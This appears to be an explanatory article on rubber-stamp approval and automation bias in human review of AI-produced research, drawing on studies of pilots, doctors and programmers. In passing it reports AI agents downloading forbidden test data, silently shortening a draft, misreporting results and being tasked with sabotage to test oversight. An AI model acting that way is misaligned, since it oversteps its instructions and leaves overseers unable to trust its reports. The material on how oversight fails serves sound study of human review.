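# Rubber-stamp approval and automation bias in human review of AI-produced research

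## What it means to approve research that an AI produced

An AI agent is a program, built around a language model, that plans its own steps, writes and runs code, and uses the results to choose its next step. Researchers now give these agents whole tasks, such as a data analysis, a change to a software project or a mathematical proof, and sometimes a complete paper. AI-produced research means code, data, analyses, proofs or papers that an AI system made wholly or mostly and then passed to a person for approval. The reviewer is the person who has to approve, correct or reject the output.

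Almost every AI research system keeps a human reviewer somewhere. In their survey *Autonomous Research Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) list the usual places: a scientist approves a hypothesis before laboratory work starts, signs off on code before it joins a project, or vets a draft before submission. The AI company Anthropic measures the automation of its own research on a scale where AI "leads" a task if it does most of the work from a high-level request, while a human "supervises, course-corrects, and approves outputs". Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) point out in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* that a person can do all of that without understanding the work. So it is an open question what the approval is worth.

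Approval comes in several formats. A pull request is a proposed change to a software project that someone reviews before it is merged. A permission prompt is an AI agent's request to carry out a single action, such as deleting a file. Decision support is software that offers a diagnosis, warning or recommendation to a person who decides.

### Checking one experiment

Suppose a researcher asks an agent whether removing duplicate documents from the training data makes a text classifier more accurate. Two hours later the agent returns 900 lines of code, a table of accuracies for six configurations, and a page of conclusions in which it claims that removing duplicates "significantly improves" accuracy. The researcher has to decide whether to put this in a paper.

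A real check of the code would establish that it defines "duplicate" as the researcher intended, that both classifiers got the same amount of training, and that no test documents leaked into the training set. Mistakes like these produce no error message. *DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă and colleagues, 2026) describes a research agent that had to group related genes into families and did so by the first letters of their names, putting all genes starting with "CD" in one family. The code ran, but the grouping made no biological sense. In another project, the same agent downloaded held-out test data despite instructions to avoid it.

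Running the code would not have exposed either problem, and running the code is what researchers mostly report doing. O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty (2026), in *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants*, analysed 506 accounts, collected in the summer of 2025, in which researchers described one task they had given to an AI tool and how they had judged the result. In 52.8% of the accounts the researcher ran the code. In 19.4% the researcher read it. Automated tests came up in about 3%, and review by a colleague in 2%. (These are recollections of single episodes, mostly with chatbots, so they may miss checks that people made and forgot to mention.)

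The table needs a different kind of check, because the reviewer has to find out which run produced each number. Finding the reported value, say 87.3, somewhere in the agent's files is not enough. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) manually examined 256 numbers from 18 agent-written papers. About four in five of the numbers that lacked proper support were in the agent's files but belonged to another experiment, metric or run. A test that only checks whether the value appears somewhere in the files accepted 87–95% of these misattributed numbers.

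The reviewer also has to ask what the table leaves out. If the agent tried forty configurations and reported the best six, the table can be misleading even though every number in it is genuine. This kind of selection is nearly impossible to detect from a finished paper. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, tested an automated auditor on research with faults of this sort, including results selected after the fact and leaked test data. With the paper alone, the auditor classified 51% of cases correctly, about the same as guessing on a balanced set. With the logs and code as well, it classified 74% correctly.

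The reviewer then checks the conclusion, including whether "significantly improves" rests on a statistical test or on a half-point gap between two single runs, and whether the cited papers support the sentences that cite them. *The Agentic Scientist* (2026) describes such a check on an agent-written manuscript before its submission to a conference. The researchers compared the code with the hypotheses and the tables with the code, and added statistical analyses. They changed a claim that one method "significantly" exceeded another to "performs on par", and removed several citations that did not support the claims attached to them.

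A proof is a partial exception. If the agent writes it in a formal language such as Lean, a small program can verify every step, so the reviewer doesn't have to. The reviewer still has to confirm that the formal statement expresses the intended theorem. Ding and colleagues note that no proof checker can guarantee this.

All of this takes time and expertise, and the amount needed to find out whether an output is right is called its verification cost. Sometimes an output can't be verified however much time and expertise the reviewer has. *Beyond the Text* (2026) assesses 188 repositories generated by research agents and finds that 92 lacked the evidence for a reliable check, in 79 cases because a dataset or trained model was unavailable. A diligent reviewer can do little more than a careless one to check such a repository, but can refuse to approve it.

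### Terms for what goes wrong

Rubber-stamp approval, or nominal sign-off, is approval that the reviewer would have given whatever the output contained. If the agent's table were replaced with a wrong one, the reviewer would still approve it. A single approval isn't enough to identify a rubber stamp, since the output may have been fine.

Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, define automation bias as the tendency to over-rely on an automated system. A slightly narrower definition, the tendency to follow an automated output instead of checking it against other available information, is more useful for research. Automation bias can lead to rubber-stamping, but each can occur without the other. A manager who signs forty analyses unopened before a deadline is rubber-stamping, but may have no particular trust in the machine. A reviewer who spends an hour on the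 classifier experiment, notices that the log disagrees with the table, and sides with the table because the agent is usually right is not rubber-stamping, but does show automation bias.

That reviewer has made a commission error, which means acting on a wrong automated recommendation despite available contrary evidence. An omission error is missing a problem because the automated system did not point it out. If the agent's summary lists two weaknesses of the experiment and the reviewer examines only those two, missing a third is an omission error.

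Automation complacency means monitoring an automated system less often than its reliability warrants, and so missing its failures. Calling someone complacent therefore implies that more checking would have been justified, which needs its own evidence. Habituation is a more neutral term. It means that attention to a repeated request or signal weakens, as when someone clicks through the two-hundredth permission prompt without reading it.

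The opposite failure is under-reliance, which means rejecting or ignoring correct automated output. A reviewer who rejects every agent-written analysis will never approve a faulty one, but will also reject a lot of good work.

### Approval rate and detection rate

The approval rate is the share of all outputs that the reviewer accepts. The detection rate is the share of faulty outputs that the reviewer catches. Organisations get the approval rate almost automatically, since every accepted pull request leaves a record. They can measure the detection rate only if somebody knows which outputs were faulty.

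Suppose an agent produces 1,000 outputs, of which 30 are faulty. A reviewer who approves everything has a 100% approval rate and catches none of the faults. A reviewer who catches 15 of the faults and rejects nothing sound has a 98.5% approval rate and a 50% detection rate. A reviewer who rejects 15 outputs at random also has a 98.5% approval rate, but catches only 1.5% of the faults on average. A perfect reviewer approves 97% of the outputs and catches every fault.

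| Reviewer | Outputs rejected | Approval rate | Faults caught | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0 | 100% | 0 | 0% |
| Rejects 15 at random | 15 | 98.5% | 0.45 on average | 1.5% |
| Catches half the faults | 15 | 98.5% | 15 | 50% |
| Catches every fault | 30 | 97% | 30 | 100% |

The second and third reviewers have identical approval rates, although one of them contributes almost nothing. If a share *p* of outputs is faulty, and the reviewer detects a share *d* of the faults and wrongly rejects a share *f* of the sound outputs, the approval rate is 1 − [*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*]. When *p* is small, *d* has little effect on the approval rate. With 3% faulty outputs and no wrongful rejections, the rate falls only from 100% with no review to 97% with perfect review.

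A high approval rate does not by itself show that reviewers are checking the work, because a reviewer who rubber-stamps everything and an excellent reviewer of an excellent system would both produce one. Ding and colleagues likewise point out that when a record holds only accept or reject decisions, nobody can tell whether an output was properly reviewed or rubber-stamped.

### Two readings of a reviewer who checks less

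Suppose a research group used to read every line its agent wrote, and now skims. The group's approval may have become nominal, so that it misses faults it would once have caught, or its members may have learned that the agent is reliable and moved their attention to where it does more good. Disagreement between these two interpretations recurs throughout this subject, and the second deserves to be taken seriously.

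Lotz and Wenzel (2026), in *Research with AI Agents*, compare approving an agent's work to relying on a laboratory analyser. A laboratory validates the analyser against reference standards and then doesn't re-check it at every use, and nobody accuses the technicians of rubber-stamping blood counts. Research groups can set up similar checks around an agent. *Separating Decision Time from Decision Quality in the Real-Time Gap* (2026) describes a project in which agents wrote the experiment and analysis scripts, but their output had to pass fixed checks before it entered the results. The researchers registered each experiment in advance, ran each analysis script first on cases with known answers, and had a program compare every reported number with the logs. The checks caught two errors, one of them a draft that an agent had shortened without reporting it. A person who approves the output of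 such a process after a light reading is relying on checks that have actually been done.

Reviewers can also have good reason to check less as an agent improves. A check is worth doing only if it takes less time than *p* × *d* × *L*, where *p* is the probability that an output is faulty, *d* is the probability that the reviewer catches the fault, and *L* is the hours of work lost if a fault slips through. If 3% of outputs are faulty and the reviewer catches half of the faults, an hour of checking is worthwhile when a missed fault would waste more than about 67 hours of work. If the agent improves until only 0.3% of its outputs are faulty, the threshold rises to about 670 hours, so skimming that was negligent last year could be the right choice today.

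But the reviewer needs to know *p*, and here the analogy with the analyser is weaker. Validation requires a fixed task and test data that represent it, as Lotz and Wenzel add, but a research agent receives a different task with every call. Reported reliability also varies widely. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) covers two case studies in which the investigators read the raw model calls and all the code. They found no sign that the agent hid or misrepresented results to improve its story, and the lead agent had caught all five misreports by subordinate agents before the final draft. On the benchmark that Alfaqeeh and colleagues re-analysed, only 21 of 135 agent-written submissions passed an integrity check. That rate depends on the judge, which was a single language model. In a sample of 30, a second judge passed twice as many submissions as the first.

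Bodkin and colleagues would reject the analyser comparison for frontier AI development. They call approval without comprehension "meaningless", and propose audits in which the people responsible must explain, without AI help, what a piece of work does, why they designed it that way and how it fails. Calling all such approval meaningless seems too strong, given the example of the technicians. The claim is much more plausible where nobody has validated the tool for the task, because the reviewer's understanding is then the only check.

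Several measurements could help tell the readings apart. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes versions of three of them for AI companies.

- **Planted errors.** A planted error is a fault that experimenters insert on purpose so that they can measure detection. It tests the counterfactual in the definition of a rubber stamp directly, by changing the content and seeing whether the decision changes. Chan and colleagues' version instructs an AI system to sabotage research work and counts how often the organisation's oversight catches it.
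- **Time spent.** Nobody checks 900 lines in twenty seconds. A long review proves less, since the clock does not record attention.
- **Faults found later.** For a random sample of outputs, a company would record who reviewed each one, which defects came to light, how severe they were, and whether they surfaced before or after approval.

Planting errors in an AI's work can show that reviewers aren't checking it, but not whether they are negligent or have sensibly stopped checking a reliable agent, since both groups would miss the errors. Judging whether the lack of review did harm requires looking at the faults that surface later. It also helps to watch how reviewers respond when conditions change. Reviewers whose trust is well founded should slow down for unfamiliar tasks and after discovering a fault, while reviewers who rubber-stamp the work spend the same few seconds on every approval.

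### Why the evidence comes from pilots, doctors and programmers

Few studies have made these measurements on researchers. O'Brien and colleagues say that studies of scientists who program are still sparse, and their own data are self-reported. Queen and colleagues ran a planted-error experiment with eight reviewers, who each had an hour to find faults in an agent-written paper. Four reviewers had the paper and the code, and only one of their 21 findings matched a planted error. The other four also had the agent's records and an AI assistant for searching them, and found an average of 3.5 planted errors each. The difference is large, but groups of four allow only a rough estimate of its size, and some of the planted errors may have been visible only in records that the first group lacked.

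Reviewers also miss flaws in work produced by humans. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) cites a trial in which 221 reviewers for a medical journal looked for eight weaknesses inserted into a manuscript. They found two on average, and 16% found none. So a low detection rate for AI output shows an effect of automation only if it is lower than the rate for human output.

Larger numbers come only from professions that have worked with automated advice for longer. In a flight simulator, the experimenter knows the true state of the aircraft and can make an instrument fail at a chosen minute. Doctors can read cases with an established diagnosis while the software gives wrong advice on some of them, so experimenters can count commission errors. Programmers are the most comparable to researchers because they review the same kind of object, and pull requests record who approved what and when.

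Studies in fields such as aviation and medicine are useful here mainly for the direction of an effect, for example whether people miss more when a system that is usually right goes wrong. The rates they measure carry over much less well, partly because a researcher may have a week to respond and a pilot only seconds. Medical test cases also have known answers, while a new research result often has none until someone repeats the work. Reconstructed cases of sign-off and experiments on checking AI-extracted data are closer to research. Audits of published papers deal with research itself. Auditors count the faults in papers that human reviewers had passed, though they can rarely find out how long the reviewers spent on them.

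## Theories of why people stop checking

Much of the theory about why people stop checking comes from process plants, where operators watch machinery that mostly runs itself. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that automating a job leaves people with the parts they do worst and takes away the practice they need to stay able to do them. Later theories put more weight on attention, mental shortcuts, or the time and effort a check takes.

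### What automation leaves for people to do

Bainbridge's argument starts with a designer who considers the operator unreliable and automates as much as possible. The operator keeps the tasks the designer couldn't work out how to automate, and must also watch the automatic system and step in when it goes wrong.

People are bad at this kind of watching. Bainbridge cites vigilance studies in which even highly motivated people could not keep their eyes usefully on a display where very little happened for more than about half an hour. An alarm can do the watching instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators write down the readings doesn't help much, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. (A reviewer who ticks through a checklist for every pull request may be doing the same thing.)

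Operators lose skill when they stop controlling a process themselves. An experienced operator corrects a process with a few smooth actions, but after months of only watching, the same person overshoots and then can't tell whether the plant is faulty or the correction was clumsy. Operators also forget how to diagnose faults, since people recall best what they use often. Bainbridge reported a concern that the operators of the day were relying on skills they had gained by running plants by hand, which their successors would never acquire. Operators have to take over when the plant is behaving abnormally, which calls for more skill than usual. The most successful systems, which rarely need a person, may therefore need the most operator training.

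Bainbridge called monitoring an automatic controller "an impossible task", even for an alert and practised operator. A company installs the controller because it makes decisions faster and better than a person can. The operator therefore can't rework those decisions as they happen, and can only judge whether they look acceptable. But if human judgement wasn't good enough to make the decisions, it is odd to rely on it to catch the controller's mistakes.

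Only some of this applies to research. The half-hour limit is for continuous watching, whereas someone reading an agent's code sets their own pace and can take breaks. Checking work can also be much easier than producing it, as with a formal proof. The loss of practice seems more relevant, because a researcher who hasn't written a statistical analysis for two years will probably be slower to see what is wrong with an agent's. But Bainbridge gives no figures for how fast such skills fade, and mostly reasons from a handful of studies.

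The argument also allows for cases where people do not defer to machines. Bainbridge reports that managers at one automated plant had to be present during the night shift, or the operators would switch the process to manual. In an experiment from 1980, computer assistance made performance worse because the operators kept making the decisions themselves and also had to check the computer.

### Attention and shortcuts

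Bainbridge attributes operators' failures partly to having too little to do, while Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, focus more on people who are overloaded. Researchers had mostly studied automation complacency in people monitoring a process and automation bias in people using decision support. Parasuraman and Manzey argue that both occur because people shift their attention from the automated task to other tasks that compete for it.

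In their model, a person starts with some readiness to rely on the system, which depends on the person's attitudes and on how reliable and consistent the system has been. When other work presses, the person shifts attention to it and either looks at the automated task less often or looks at the relevant evidence without taking it in. The system is usually right, so this usually saves effort without causing harm, and the person becomes more ready to rely on it. When the system fails, the person makes an omission or commission error.

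Success can make people less careful even when no machine is involved. *Complacency*, an article by the aviation-safety consultancy Aerossurance, describes a near miss on a British railway in 2015. A team of track workers had walked back from their site with trains still running, and nothing had happened. After lunch they did it again without having the line closed, and a train nearly hit them.

If people miss failures because other tasks compete for their attention, they should miss fewer when they have no other tasks. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh found this in a 1993 flight simulation. People overlooked many failures of a reliable system when they had other tasks, but few when monitoring was their only task. This seems to conflict with Bainbridge's account, in which the operator has little else to do. However, Bainbridge had much rarer events in mind, while even the reliable automation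 in this type of experiment fails about twice in ten minutes.

Parasuraman and Riley had already connected the two problems in 1997. They used the term "misuse" for overreliance on automation, which can lead to monitoring failures or biased decisions.

Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka, psychologists who studied automation bias in the 1990s, attribute it to a mental shortcut. People normally make a decision by gathering several pieces of information and weighing them. An automated recommendation is conspicuous, takes almost no effort to read and is usually right, so people use it instead of gathering that information. Suppose the agent's report on the classifier experiment says "no test documents appear in the training set". A reviewer who takes the shortcut reads that line and considers the matter checked, without deciding to skip the check.

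These explanations suggest different remedies. Time free of other work should help a reviewer who was distracted. It may not help a reviewer who takes the agent's statement as the answer, because that reviewer doesn't know there is anything left to look for. Both problems probably occur, and a missed fault alone isn't enough to tell which one caused it.

The attentional model covers both the reviewer who never opened the log and the reviewer who looked straight at the contradiction in it and failed to register it. If both count as failures of attention, it is hard to say what any other kind of failure would look like. To test the model, an experimenter would need a measure of attention that doesn't depend on whether the reviewer caught the fault.

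### Other checkers and rare faults

A reviewer may also check less because someone else is supposed to be checking. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility. In an experiment by Darley and Latané (1968), students heard over an intercom what they took to be another student having a seizure. Of those who believed nobody else could hear it, 85% went for help before the seizure ended, compared with 31% of those who believed four others were listening.

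Researchers on automation bias, including Mosier and Skitka, have suggested that people can treat a computer as one of these others. A finding about emergencies may not apply well to paperwork, but AI-produced research does tend to pass through several reviews. The agent tests its own code, a second agent criticises it, two co-authors read the draft and a journal sends it to referees. Suppose a careful reviewer working alone would miss 20% of faults. Four reviewers who each rely on the others, and so catch only 20% apiece, would together miss about 41%, even if their misses were independent (0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41).

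Even people who are trying to find something miss it more often when it is rare. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), people looked for tools among other objects in cluttered pictures. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. This is probably because people who seldom find anything give up sooner, or want stronger evidence before reporting a find. The percentages shouldn't be applied to research, because searching a picture takes seconds and reading an analysis takes hours. But if the same effect occurs in research review, reviewers will miss a larger share of an agent's faults as the agent becomes more reliable.

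### When a check pays

Skipping a check could be a reasonable choice rather than a lapse. Gemma Innes-Jones, a safety specialist whom Aerossurance quotes, describes operators as weighing the lighter workload of monitoring less against the risk that the automation fails. The previous section's rule for when a check is worth doing makes this trade-off precise.

As before, *p* is the chance of a fault, *d* the chance that a check finds it and *L* the hours lost if it slips through. Let *c* be the verification cost, also in hours. A reviewer who approves without checking can expect to lose *p* × *L*. A reviewer who checks spends *c*, and can still expect to lose *p* × (1 − *d*) × *L* through the faults that the check misses. Subtracting one from the other, checking pays when

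*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*.

(This leaves out the cost of repairing a fault once someone has found it, and the cost of rejecting sound work by mistake.)

Suppose *d* = 0.8, *L* = 10 hours and *c* = 0.5 hours. If 12% of an agent's outputs are faulty, a half-hour check saves an expected 0.96 hours (*p* × *d* × *L*), so it is worth doing. If the agent improves until *p* = 0.02, the same check saves only 0.16 hours, or about ten minutes, so it is no longer worth doing. The break-even fault rate is *c* / (*d* × *L*), which here is 6.25%.

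Now suppose that the reviewer follows this rule exactly, over 1,000 outputs.

| Fault rate | Expected saving per check | Does the reviewer check? | Faults missed | Hours spent checking or lost to faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 0.96 hours | Yes | 24 | 740 |
| 6% | 0.48 hours | No | 60 | 600 |
| 2% | 0.16 hours | No | 20 | 200 |

When the agent's fault rate halves from 12% to 6%, the number of faults in the approved work rises from 24 to 60, because the reviewer has stopped checking. The reviewer hasn't made a mistake, because the total time required has fallen by 140 hours. More faults can also get through when the agent produces more work. At a 2% fault rate, 20 faults get through per 1,000 outputs, but if the agent produces 3,000 outputs in the same period, 60 get through.

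When output becomes harder to check, a reviewer following the rule can stop checking even if the agent is no more trustworthy than before. Suppose the analyses become so long and technical that a check takes two hours and finds only 40% of the faults. The break-even fault rate then rises to 50%. At the old fault rate of 12%, a two-hour check saves an expected 0.48 hours, so the reviewer stops checking. Checking would be worthwhile again only if a missed fault wasted more than about 42 hours. This is worse than the situation in the table, because the sign-off has become nominal and nobody has any new reason to trust the agent.

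The rule also assumes that the person who does the check bears the whole loss from a missed fault. In research, the loss often falls on others, since a faulty analysis may waste the time of a colleague who builds on it or of strangers who try to repeat it. If the reviewer bears a share *s* of the loss, the reviewer's own rule becomes *p* × *d* × *s* × *L* > *c*. With the 12% agent, the original half-hour check and a quarter of the loss, the left side is 0.24 hours, so the check isn't worth the reviewer's time. It would still save the community as a whole 0.96 hours for half an hour of work. With these numbers, a self-interested reviewer will skip checks that the community would want done whenever the fault rate is between 6.25% and 25%. Training the reviewer to be more vigilant would not address the cause, which is self-interest rather than bias or inattention.

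The quantities in the rule aren't fixed either. If Bainbridge is right about practice, a reviewer who stops checking will slowly get worse at it, so *d* falls and *c* rises. The visual-search results suggest that *d* also falls when *p* falls. A reviewer could therefore be right to skip each check as it comes up, and after a year find that a check that would once have been worth doing no longer is. The simple rule misses this because it treats every output separately.

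The reviewer also has to estimate *p*, and a short run of good results is weak evidence. If the agent's true fault rate is exactly at the break-even point of 6.25%, a check that catches 80% of faults will find a fault one time in twenty. Twenty checks in a row would then find nothing more than a third of the time. The reviewer would need 59 clean checks before the chance of such a run fell below 5%, and this only works if the tasks stay similar. So one way to tell well-founded trust from drift is to ask how many checks the reviewer did before starting to skim. Occasional checks after that point are still useful, because a reviewer who never checks cannot learn that *p* has gone up.

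The cost model can't explain why a reviewer who already has the contradictory log open accepts the table anyway, since using the log would take almost no effort. Explaining that case still requires something like the shortcut, or the failure to take in what one is looking at.

### The dispute over complacency

If skipping a check can be the right choice, a missed fault doesn't prove that the reviewer was complacent. Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki made this argument in 2000 about people who monitor machines. Someone watching several instruments can look at only one at a time, so they will miss some signals even if they follow the best possible schedule. Nobody can establish complacency without first working out that schedule. In the example above, the reviewer of the 2% agent misses every fault but is not complacent. Aerossurance also quotes Moray and Inagaki as saying that calling behaviour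 complacent blames the operator for what may be poor system design.

Bagheri and Jamieson, in *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*, tried to supply the missing schedule for checking. They had used an eye tracker to record where 24 people looked during a flight simulation with three equally important tasks: steering, managing fuel, and watching four gauges whose faults an automatic system usually corrected. The system corrected 87.5% of the faults throughout for some participants, 56.25% for others, and alternated between the two rates for the rest. Using their model, they calculated that the best interval between looks at the gauges was about 4.3 seconds for every group.

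Participants with the constantly reliable system looked at the gauges too seldom, and less often than the other groups, which resembles complacency. But after the first half-hour they began to monitor more efficiently, and later in the experiment they came close to the other groups. Bagheri and Jamieson take this improvement as evidence against complacency, which should grow as people get used to a reliable system.

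Their benchmark, however, scores the percentage of failures that a person misses, so missing both failures in a reliable ten-minute block counts the same as missing all seven in an unreliable one. The best rate of looking therefore hardly depends on reliability. Under the cost model, which counts each missed fault, the best rate falls when there are fewer faults to find. The same eye movements can be complacent by one standard and sensible by the other. Moray and Inagaki are right that a charge of complacency needs a benchmark, but choosing one means deciding how much each missed fault matters.

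Dekker and Hollnagel (2004), in *Human factors and folk models*, object to the concept of complacency itself. They call it a folk model, an everyday notion presented as science. They argue that it replaces one label with another instead of breaking a large idea into measurable parts, that no observation could refute it, and that people apply it to situations it was never meant for. They would rather study characteristics of performance than uncertain states of mind.

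Dekker (2015), in *The danger of losing situation awareness*, makes the same criticism of Parasuraman and Manzey's attentional model, which links complacency to a loss of situation awareness, a person's grasp of what is going on. Dekker repeats John Flach's older complaint that such explanations are circular, because they attribute the lost awareness to complacency and then cite the lost awareness as evidence of complacency. Dekker is also concerned with how these explanations are used to assign blame. American investigators cited both complacency and lost situation awareness to explain why an airline crew took off from the wrong runway at Lexington, an accident that killed 49 people, and prosecutors in another case argued that an operator who had "lost situation awareness" was criminally negligent.

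Complacency is an easy label to apply. Aerossurance reports that British rail investigators classified accidents and incidents involving track workers back to 2005 and found "complacency and over familiarity" in 75% of them. Aerossurance wonders whether "complacency" had become a convenient word.

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2008) replied that a large body of experiments supports constructs of this type. Researchers can measure them through behaviour, physiology and self-reports, separately from performance, and can therefore find them to be wrong. They set out to defend situation awareness, mental workload and trust in automation, so their reply supports complacency only indirectly.

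Neither side has changed its position since. Endsley and Sasangohar (2025), in *Human factors and ergonomics*, say that the 2008 reply "thoroughly debunked" the folk-model critique. They cite Endsley's own meta-analysis of 243 studies, in which 89% of the studies with objective measures of situation awareness found that it predicted performance, with an average correlation of 0.46. This is good evidence that situation awareness is more than a word for bad outcomes, but it is little evidence about complacency, which needs its own measurements. On the other side, *The ironies of human factors* (2025) returns to Bainbridge and criticizes the discipline for treating variation in how people work as a liability to remove, when few of its usual solutions would work without it. A reviewer who skims nine outputs and spends a day on the tenth shows this kind of variation, and is reviewing well if the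 tenth was the strange one.

The critics are right that calling a reviewer complacent explains nothing if the only evidence is the fault that got through, but the defenders are right that better evidence is obtainable. In Bagheri and Jamieson's experiment, participants with the reliable system came to look at the gauges more efficiently but still detected failures poorly, so an experimenter can measure looking separately from catching. A count of looks also meets Dekker and Hollnagel's demand for a characteristic of performance rather than a guess about someone's mind. A research group could similarly record which files a reviewer opened and for how long. Comparing that record with a benchmark is harder, because few groups know their agent's fault rate, and fewer still know how many faults their own checks would find.

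## Flight-simulator experiments

Much of the dispute over complacency concerns a few laboratory experiments from the 1990s. Participants did several tasks at once in a desktop cockpit simulation, while software handled part of the work.

### Watching gauges that mostly correct themselves

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, had 40 people work through four half-hour sessions. In the multi-task version, participants steered, managed fuel, and watched four gauges, the same three jobs as in Bagheri and Jamieson's eye-tracking experiment. When the software failed to correct a gauge fault, the participant had to notice the straying pointer and press a key.

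*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes the multi-task design in more detail. Each ten-minute block contained 16 gauge faults, and the software corrected either 14 or 9 of them. That number stayed the same for some participants and alternated for the rest. A red light came on whenever the software found a fault. When it missed one, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the gauge went back to normal after ten seconds whether or not the participant had noticed. Participants got feedback when they caught a fault, but not when they missed one.

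Participants detected 33% of the software's failures if its reliability was constant and 82% if it varied. When people only had to watch the gauges, they caught almost every failure, regardless of the software's reliability.

In the 1993 article, Parasuraman and colleagues wrote that the gap between the groups appeared at about 20 minutes. In the 1992 report, it was not significant in the first ten-minute block but was in all eleven later blocks. The constant-reliability group's detection rate was low throughout rather than declining gradually, while the other group's rose above 80% after the fourth block. Both groups had caught faults at similarly high rates when they practised without the software, so most of the loss seems to have come soon after the software took over.

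More surprisingly, people whose constant software corrected only 9 faults in 16 monitored it no better than people whose software corrected 14. The subgroups were small, so only a large difference would have shown up. Parasuraman and colleagues had predicted that consistency would matter, based on the psychologist Ellen Langer's idea that people form a fixed view of a device when they first meet it and don't revise that view as long as the device keeps behaving in the same way. The result suggests that reviewers may not adjust their checking to an agent's actual fault rate.

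The experimenters told both groups to concentrate on the steering and the fuel, but also said that the software was imperfect and that participants had to catch whatever it missed. The group that caught far more failures steered and managed fuel about as well as the other group, with no measurable difference. This weakens the objection that the other group was sensibly skipping checks to follow the instructions, because participants who neglected the gauges to concentrate on steering and fuel should have done better at those tasks.

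The software stopped working altogether for the last 20 minutes. The constant-reliability group then caught more faults than before, but still fewer than the other group.

In 1996, Molloy and Parasuraman ran a version with a single failure, which is much closer to the rare events that worried Bainbridge. About half of the participants who were handling several tasks missed it, and more of them missed it when it came late in the session. Each participant contributed only one hit or miss, so the proportion is a rough estimate.

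### Students with and without an aid

Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, describes an experiment that compared people with and without an automated aid. Eighty undergraduates each flew eight simulated flights of about eight minutes. They steered with a joystick, pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a marked point on a map, and pressed other buttons when gauges entered a red zone. Across the eight flights, 100 events required a response.

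Half of the students had an aid that announced events on the screen and gave instructions for responding. It was right on 88 events, failed to announce 6, and gave a wrong instruction on another 6. Skitka told these students that the aid could fail in both ways, and that the map and gauges were always accurate. Those instruments alone provided all the information needed for a perfect score.

On the six events that the aid failed to announce, students with the aid missed an average of 2.44, while students without one missed 0.18. The events were the same, so the difference of more than two omission errors per person was an effect of having the aid. (Skitka's discussion gives the aided group 65% accuracy on these events, but 2.44 misses out of six leaves 59%. The 65% is probably a mix-up with the share of wrong instructions that students followed.)

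The commission errors were more frequent. Students followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions. Almost half followed five or six, and only one followed none. A follow-up with 144 students, which also tested training and two-person crews, found somewhat lower averages of 1.85 omission errors and 3.25 commission errors, again out of six.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published the first experiment as a journal article, *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999). In the abstract, they stress that people without the aid did better at monitoring. According to the NASA report, however, the aided group did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses against the unaided group's 83.68. A breakdown by type of event shows that the two statements are compatible.

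| What the aid did | Events | Correct with aid | Correct without aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the right instruction | 88 | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| Failed to announce the event | 6 | 3.56 | 5.82 |
| Gave a wrong instruction | 6 | 2.08 | about 6 |
| All events | 100 | 88.67 | 83.68 |

Skitka does not report the unaided score in the third row, but the totals imply it. Compared with people working unaided, those with the aid handled about 11 more events correctly where it was right and about 6 fewer where it was wrong or silent. If people behaved the same way at other fault rates, the aid would raise the total score as long as fewer than about a fifth of its outputs were faulty.

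That estimate is rough, partly because the scoring differed between rows. On the unannounced events, Skitka counted any response, even an incorrect one, as noticing the event. This probably explains why unaided students scored 97% on those events but only 82% on the 88 events, though the two kinds should have looked the same to them. The two groups can still be compared fairly on the unannounced events because the same rule applied to both.

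The total also counts every event equally. An organisation that only cares about average output could reasonably conclude from the bottom row that its staff should use the aid. If a single missed fault can invalidate a paper, the two middle rows matter more. In either case, the aid's faults led to errors that the students could have prevented by looking at another part of the screen.

The aid also didn't free up much attention for other work. The aided students steered no better than the others and found the whole exercise just as difficult.

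### Distrust that did not help

The students underestimated the aid, so overestimating it does not seem to explain why they followed its wrong instructions. They guessed that it announced about 81% of events and that about 82% of its instructions were right, but both figures were actually about 94%. They made these estimates after the flights, so their opinion may have been higher earlier on. Still, they had heard from the start that the aid was fallible, and anyone who thinks nearly one instruction in five is wrong has good reason to check the gauges.

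Within the aided group, students who agreed that the aid let them off-load responsibility, or that it made them more accurate, made more errors of both kinds, with correlations between 0.44 and 0.66. In the table of correlations, students who thought the aid failed more often made fewer errors, but Skitka concludes in the text that those who thought it most reliable made the fewest. If the table is right, a little extra distrust may have helped, but it is equally possible that the students who checked the gauges both avoided the errors and noticed more of the aid's faults.

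A recent experiment with professionals also found a gap between what people report and what they do. In *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025) had 17 active-duty military aviators perform four simulated tasks, any of which they could hand over to automation that was either 70% or 90% reliable. Neither their general trust in technology nor their trust in this system predicted how much they used it. They were more likely to accept a prompt to switch it on when their workload was high. Seventeen people are too few to rule out a modest effect of trust, but the result is a reason to be wary of surveys that ask researchers how far they trust an AI system, since someone could sincerely report little trust and still approve everything.

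### Failing to look, or looking and discounting

The students who followed wrong instructions may never have looked at the gauges, or may have looked and believed the aid instead. Putting the contrary evidence in front of people would help in the first case, but in the second they would see it and dismiss it.

Skitka tried to separate these explanations with three written scenarios, each given to 60 to 70 students. In one, the student is a pilot who hears a bang and smells smoke. The computer reports a fire in engine 1, but the gauges show that engine 1 is normal and engine 2 is failing. After confirming that they understood both messages, students made 18 choices between the engines. Each time, Skitka told them how reliable the computer and the gauges each were and whether an airport was near.

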